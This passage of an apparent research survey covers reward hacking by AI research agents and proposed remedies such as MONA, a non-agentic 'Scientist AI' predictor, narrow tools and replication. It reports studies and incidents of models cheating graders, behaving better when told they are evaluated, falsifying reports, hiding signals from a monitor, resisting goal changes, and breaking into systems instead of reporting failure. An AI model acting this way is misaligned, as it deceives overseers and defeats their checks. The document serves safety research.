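The Anthropic team had also tested whether it helps to tell a model that cheating is allowed. The idea is that a model that breaks a rule to earn reward may learn to break rules, while one with permission may learn only the exploit. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the instructions, from forbidding cheating to requesting it. Olmo 7B learned to cheat with every version, soonest when they asked it to and latest when they told it not to. They found no clear reduction in wider misbehaviour, whereas Anthropic's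 results were clearer. However, they used a training setting that they later found to produce less misbehaviour anyway, so a benefit would have been harder to detect.

These results suggest that the survey's conclusion needs qualifying. Cheating can spread, but how far depends on the model, the test and how the model learned about the exploits. The researchers had also planted the exploits and told the models about them. In ordinary research training, a model would have to find weaknesses by itself. Models do this, but what they learn from weaknesses they find themselves might be different. Neither this experiment nor the one with o3 compared research tasks with other kinds of training.

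A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, so tests could underestimate how much it misbehaves elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues added a sentence to one cheating model's instructions saying that it was being evaluated, and this reduced its misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well did. The model also behaved well in every attempt where its written reasoning mentioned the evaluation. The samples were small and covered only two models, so the effect may not be real.

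### Training that rewards honesty

If cheating can carry over to new settings, good habits might too, and research has an unusual number of ways to penalize wishful thinking. For example, an agent might test a useless change, get a lucky score and treat it as a success. The agent is rewarded if the environment ends there. But if it has to build on the change for 20 more experiments and the grader reruns the final program, it wastes its effort and will probably score lower than an agent that checked the result first.

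This kind of reward favours accurate beliefs, but it favours accurate reports only if the grader compares them with what happened. An agent could carefully track its failed experiments, use them to choose better ones, and then report only the successes in its paper. The automated scientists that Luo and colleagues tested chose which results to report in roughly this way.

The strongest support for the hopeful view comes from the shadow evaluations, where both agents dropped their more impressive claims when experiments failed, even though a more flattering paper might have pleased a careless reviewer. But their caution could have come from Anthropic's other training of the model, and they showed it while still doing research. A better test would train two copies of a model, one on research with checked reports and one on something else, and compare their honesty in a different kind of work.

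Højmark and colleagues found reason to doubt that a model rewarded for honesty would stay honest. They trained some copies of o3 on documents saying that graders rewarded completing a task at all costs, and others on documents saying that graders rewarded honestly admitting failure. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it could not finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's beliefs about the grader had little effect on its honesty early in the training run but a large effect late in the run.

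The late version of o3 could therefore be fairly honest while it believed that graders rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. This might be good enough for a laboratory that checks every report, but it would be a poor basis for trusting an agent whose work nobody could check. However, the run included no safety training, so it does not show that the honesty of released models depends as much on what they believe graders reward.

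### Punishment and patience

A trait may carry over widely without ever conflicting with human oversight. For example, a persistent agent can be useful and still stop when someone tells it to. The argument holds only if the model treats being stopped, corrected or retrained as an obstacle to overcome.

Ngo and colleagues describe how a model might behave if it had a long-term goal and understood its situation. It would have reason to earn high rewards in training, because people would then be more likely to trust it and give it more to do, and training would be less likely to change its goal. It would therefore look well behaved until it could pursue the goal more directly, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

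Punishing bad behaviour might not help. If developers catch a model trying to bypass a security measure and give that attempt a large negative reward, the model may learn not to bypass security, or it may learn to wait until nobody can catch it. Cotra expects the second lesson to be common in very capable models. She admits that this makes the evidence hard to interpret, because both lessons lead to fewer visible problems. People who worry about an AI takeover and people who don't could then cite the same test results in support of their views for years.

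This part of the argument depends heavily on how far ahead a model plans. A model whose goals concern only its current attempt gains nothing from power it could use next month. Most research environments give a score after minutes or hours, which may favour models with such short-term goals. Training on longer projects would weaken this protection against power-seeking, and scoring short attempts does not guarantee it. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude models planned beyond the current attempt to stop training from changing a goal they had already learned.

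Another reply is that ambitious people mostly respect moral limits, so ambitious models might too. Cotra thinks the comparison fails because a group that did not share the models' interests would control them almost completely, and even people who were not psychopaths might rebel in that position. Her answer assumes that training gives models interests that human control frustrates, which is the point in dispute.

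In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a hacking exercise that contains a configuration mistake and cannot be solved within the permitted limits. An agent that has learned only to succeed may break into something else, rather than report that it failed, as it would if it had learned when to give up.

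Anthropic also says it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. The company evidently thinks such environments contribute to the problem, but the incidents can't show how much, because the models had also learned from pretraining and many other kinds of task.

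## Ways to train research systems with different incentives

Developers can repair faults found in a training environment, protect the evaluation code, correct a predictor with real results, or give the model permission to cheat. After any of these changes, training still rewards the model for getting a high score at the end of a task. Other proposals change what the reward depends on, or keep the trained model from acting at all.

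### Approving a step before anyone sees the result

Some cheating takes several steps that each look harmless. An agent might write a weak test early in a project and much later write a bad program that passes it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and proposes a way to avoid it even when nobody can detect it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a step credit for everything that follows:

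value of a step = reward for the step + expected later rewards

The weak test therefore gets credit for the marks that the bad program earns. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) replaces the later rewards with a judgement:

value of a step = reward for the step + reviewer's approval

The approval is the reviewer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, and it must be made without using the actual outcome. The reviewer could be a person, another model or a research team. The agent still sees the results of its experiments and can respond to them in its next step, but training doesn't reward the earlier step for those results.

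Farquhar and colleagues tested this on programming problems with Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. In the first step, the model turned a problem into ten test cases, and a language model scored them for correctness. In the second, it wrote a program and was rewarded for passing its own tests. The scores did not require the tests to cover the whole problem. If the task were to recognise prime numbers, the model could test only numbers that aren't prime, such as 4, 6 and 8, and then write a program that always answers "no".

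Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 for correctness, and the program then earns 1 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a total of 2 and thorough tests to 1.6, which pushes the model towards easy tests. Under MONA, the first step earns 1 either way, so the model gains nothing by making the tests easy.

The researchers ran each method ten times, using the same scores. Ordinary training led the models to write easy tests, and their programs did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA led to lower scores in training but better programs. The models tried the cheat under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

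Another test gives clearer numbers. In a small grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. Blocking the camera lets it push in two boxes and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released, along with the best result from Heath's own small experiment:

| Training | Cheats | Does the task as intended |
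|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect reviewer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned reviewer (Heath) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned reviewer consisted of simple statistical models that estimated how likely an action was to lead to proper or improper behaviour. The agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, and an agent that usually fails at a task has little opportunity to cheat. The last row therefore doesn't show that MONA is safe with an imperfect reviewer, but it does suggest that much of the good performance in the row above came from having a perfect one.

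The reviewer also has to ignore outcomes. In a third test, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect the hints. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval on having a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision.

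For research, this means a reviewer has to judge an experiment before seeing its results. That is sometimes easy. In the shadow evaluations, a reviewer would not have needed to know whether an idea worked to object to dropping it after tests on a few small datasets. But experts often misjudge which ideas will succeed, and an agent trained on their approval would learn to misjudge the same ideas. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016 with the help of a move that top players first thought was a mistake. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move.

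MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers. The agent still benefits from making a bad plan sound good, and in Goel and colleagues' experiment this incentive made plans more thorough but less feasible. A reviewer could try to catch this by reading the model's reasoning. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, advise developers to hide that reasoning from automated graders so that models don't learn to evade the people and programs that monitor it.

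Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect most cheating and the possible harm was limited. OpenAI's agents have since attacked outside companies, so the possible harm now looks less limited.

### A system that predicts and leaves the acting to other code

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a more radical change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. They want it to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and eventually help build more capable AI safely.

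They argue that predictions are enough to design experiments, without a reinforcement-learning agent. A standard way to do this is to choose the experiment that should reveal most about which theory is right:

expected information = uncertainty about the result − average uncertainty once the true theory is known

Suppose two theories are equally likely. In experiment A, one theory gives a 90% chance of a reaction and the other gives 10%. In experiment B, the chances are 60% and 50%. A is expected to give 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right, and B only 0.007, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A short program can calculate this from the predictions and select A. The predictor is not rewarded for the reaction taking place or for anyone choosing the experiment.

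*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how training should keep the predictor disinterested. The training data record most text as something a person claimed. If an author writes that a drug works, the data record that the author claimed this, and the predictor has to estimate separately how likely the drug is to work. It can then attribute a claim to the author's mistake or self-interest instead of learning to write similar claims. Each training run also uses a fixed dataset, and the effects of the predictor's answers never change its weights during that run. Developers can add the results of later experiments to the data for the next run.

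An obvious objection is that useful research needs action. Somebody has to run the experiment, notice that the sample has leaked and decide what to try instead. Bengio and colleagues' reply is to put the actions in separate code that people can inspect, and to have the predictor estimate the risk of each one. With p as the probability of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action, and q as the probability if it does nothing, the code calculates

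extra risk = log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q))

and withholds the answer if this exceeds a limit. If p is 1% and q is 0.1%, for example, the extra risk is 2.3, so a limit of 1 would block the answer.

This reply works best where people can write down the possible steps in advance. PoLARIS already divides the work in a similar way. The reply works less well for the GPU machines that kept crashing in the shadow evaluation, because no one had written code for that fault. The code could repeatedly ask the predictor what a skilled engineer would do next and carry out the answer. But then the system would behave much like an agent, and the 2026 argument does not cover the safety of agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

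Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea, and Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported its launch in June 2025. Its main result on safety so far is the mathematical argument in the 2026 paper, which limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of accuracy, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

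The argument does not cover deliberate misuse or harm from a single honest mistake. It also lists what a program for separating claims from facts would have to achieve, but does not supply one. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test those assumptions. LawZero is currently researching agents based on the predictor. MONA's experiments are small, but they measured what trained models did, which the proof cannot do.

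### Dividing research among narrow tools

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether very capable AI has to be a single agent. In his Comprehensive AI Services, many systems would each perform a particular kind of task, and together they could do everything a general AI might. Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. These services could include AI research itself. In a 2018 EA Global talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler describes agents as useful products of the technology but not central to it.

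The original A-Lab divided its work among specialised programs in roughly this way, and developers could train or test each one on its own task. A model rewarded for predicting a good baking temperature gains nothing from obtaining more computing power or staying in use longer.

Narrow tools can still exploit their graders, and a mistake in one part can lead to a false claim about the whole, as it did with the A-Lab's X-ray analysis. Dividing the work limits what each tool could gain by exploiting its grader, but somebody still has to check whether the tools' results make sense together.

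A more practical objection is that general agents may displace narrow services because they are more useful. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each takes a tool one hour and a person three hours to check the output and prepare the next stage, for a total of 40 hours. If an agent replaced the person and took six minutes per stage, the project would take 11 hours with the same tools, so a laboratory under competitive pressure would have a strong reason to use the agent.

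This seems to be happening, although the narrow tools are still in use. An AI agent now plans the A-Lab's experiments, and GPT-Synopsys is meant to operate existing chip-design software. In both cases the agent takes over coordination between tools, where planning, access and long-term incentives matter most. Specialised training can also beat general ability, as it did with ether0, but ether0 can't hold a conversation, so a chemist would need something else to connect it to the rest of a project.

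Nobody has run a test like MONA's that compares a set of narrow tools with a general agent on the same research and measures both cheating and results. Such a test would have to include the people or programs that connect the tools, because connecting them is the work that agents are taking over.

### Waiting until a result holds up

A developer who wants to keep rewarding results can demand better evidence before giving the reward. Heath describes an automated laboratory that earns rewards for statistically significant findings. It could learn to collect data selectively, stop when the results happen to look significant, or change its hypothesis after seeing the results. If a useless treatment has a 5% chance of passing a test, checking after each of five equal batches of data and stopping at the first success raises that chance to about 14%. If the developer also required an independent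 repeat with a fixed amount of data, the treatment would pass the repeat only 5% of the time, so stopping early would rarely earn a reward.

Replication can require far fewer experiments than doing everything twice. Suppose a system tests 1,000 ideas, of which 20 really work. The test detects 80% of the good ideas and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones, which leaves 16 real successes and 49 false ones. Repeating only these 65 experiments would leave about 13 real successes and 2 or 3 false ones. The share of rewarded results that are real would rise from 25% to 84%, with only 6.5% more experiments. However, about three good ideas would fail the repeat and receive no reward.

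The extra cost grows as the model improves. In the reinforcement-learning run that Lin and colleagues priced, repeating half the experiments once would add about $8 million. Each reward would also arrive later. That may be tolerable when a repeat takes 25 minutes, but a second laboratory might need months to make a material or run an animal study, and training would have to pause or continue without the result.

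A repeat also has to use a different grader, such as a second instrument or a program that other people wrote, to catch errors in the original grader. Repeating an experiment with the same grader only rules out luck. Running one of Sakana's faulty kernels again with the same grader would produce the same false speed-up. Another laboratory could repeat an A-Lab recipe perfectly, obtain the same disordered powder and misidentify it with the same software. If another AI does the repeat, its reward should not depend on confirming the claim.

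Where the result is a prediction or a program, developers can instead test it on data the agent has never seen. In MONA's programming test, separate high-quality tests exposed the bad programs. Farquhar and colleagues used these tests only for measurement, but rewarding the model for passing them would also have removed its incentive to write easy tests. Someone would then have had to write good tests for every problem, which is the work that having the model write tests was meant to avoid.

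Hidden data also become a less reliable test with reuse. If the same hidden set supplies the reward for thousands of attempts, the model can gradually adapt to it without seeing any of the examples, because changes that suit that set earn higher scores. Developers can replace the data regularly and keep a final set that never affects training. They can also reward the model for predicting future measurements. It can't have seen next month's measurements, but the reward is delayed by a month.

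Replication is a good remedy for false discoveries, but it does little to prevent power-seeking because it doesn't show how the agent obtained its result. If an agent used stolen computing power to find a faster kernel, the kernel would still pass every replication. Rewarding complete projects only after a successful replication might also encourage agents to plan over much longer periods, which Ngo and colleagues consider one way that broad goals could arise.

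### Matching the training to the research

Rewards that depend on fresh data and a second grader suit kernels, training recipes and other programs that run in minutes. Independent checks of these programs are quick, and the best solutions may look strange to an expert, so requiring approval in advance could lose much of the benefit. The agent doesn't need internet access for most of this work, which limits what it could do to obtain a score.

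Narrow tools make sense for steps that many projects share and that people know how to check, such as estimating a crystal's energy or verifying a circuit. A laboratory that tests many recipes from a known range could combine these tools with a predictor like Scientist AI and a simple program that chooses experiments. A different instrument should confirm the laboratory's claims of new materials before anyone trains a model on them.

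MONA is most attractive when results take years or when one hidden shortcut could do serious damage. Clinical trial design is an example, because experts can judge the group sizes and the choice of measurements long before they know whether the drug works. Some safety research is similar. MONA is less suitable for problems on which experts have made no progress, because an agent trained on their approval may repeat their mistakes.

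Open-ended AI research is the hardest case, because an agent has to choose questions, repair unexpected faults and act over many days. A laboratory could have reviewers approve each major step and require replication of the final result. But if the replication determined the reward for the earlier steps, it would restore the incentive that MONA removes. To avoid that, the laboratory would have to train the agent on the approvals and use replication only to decide which results to believe. It would then lose some of the unexpected discoveries that make automated research attractive.
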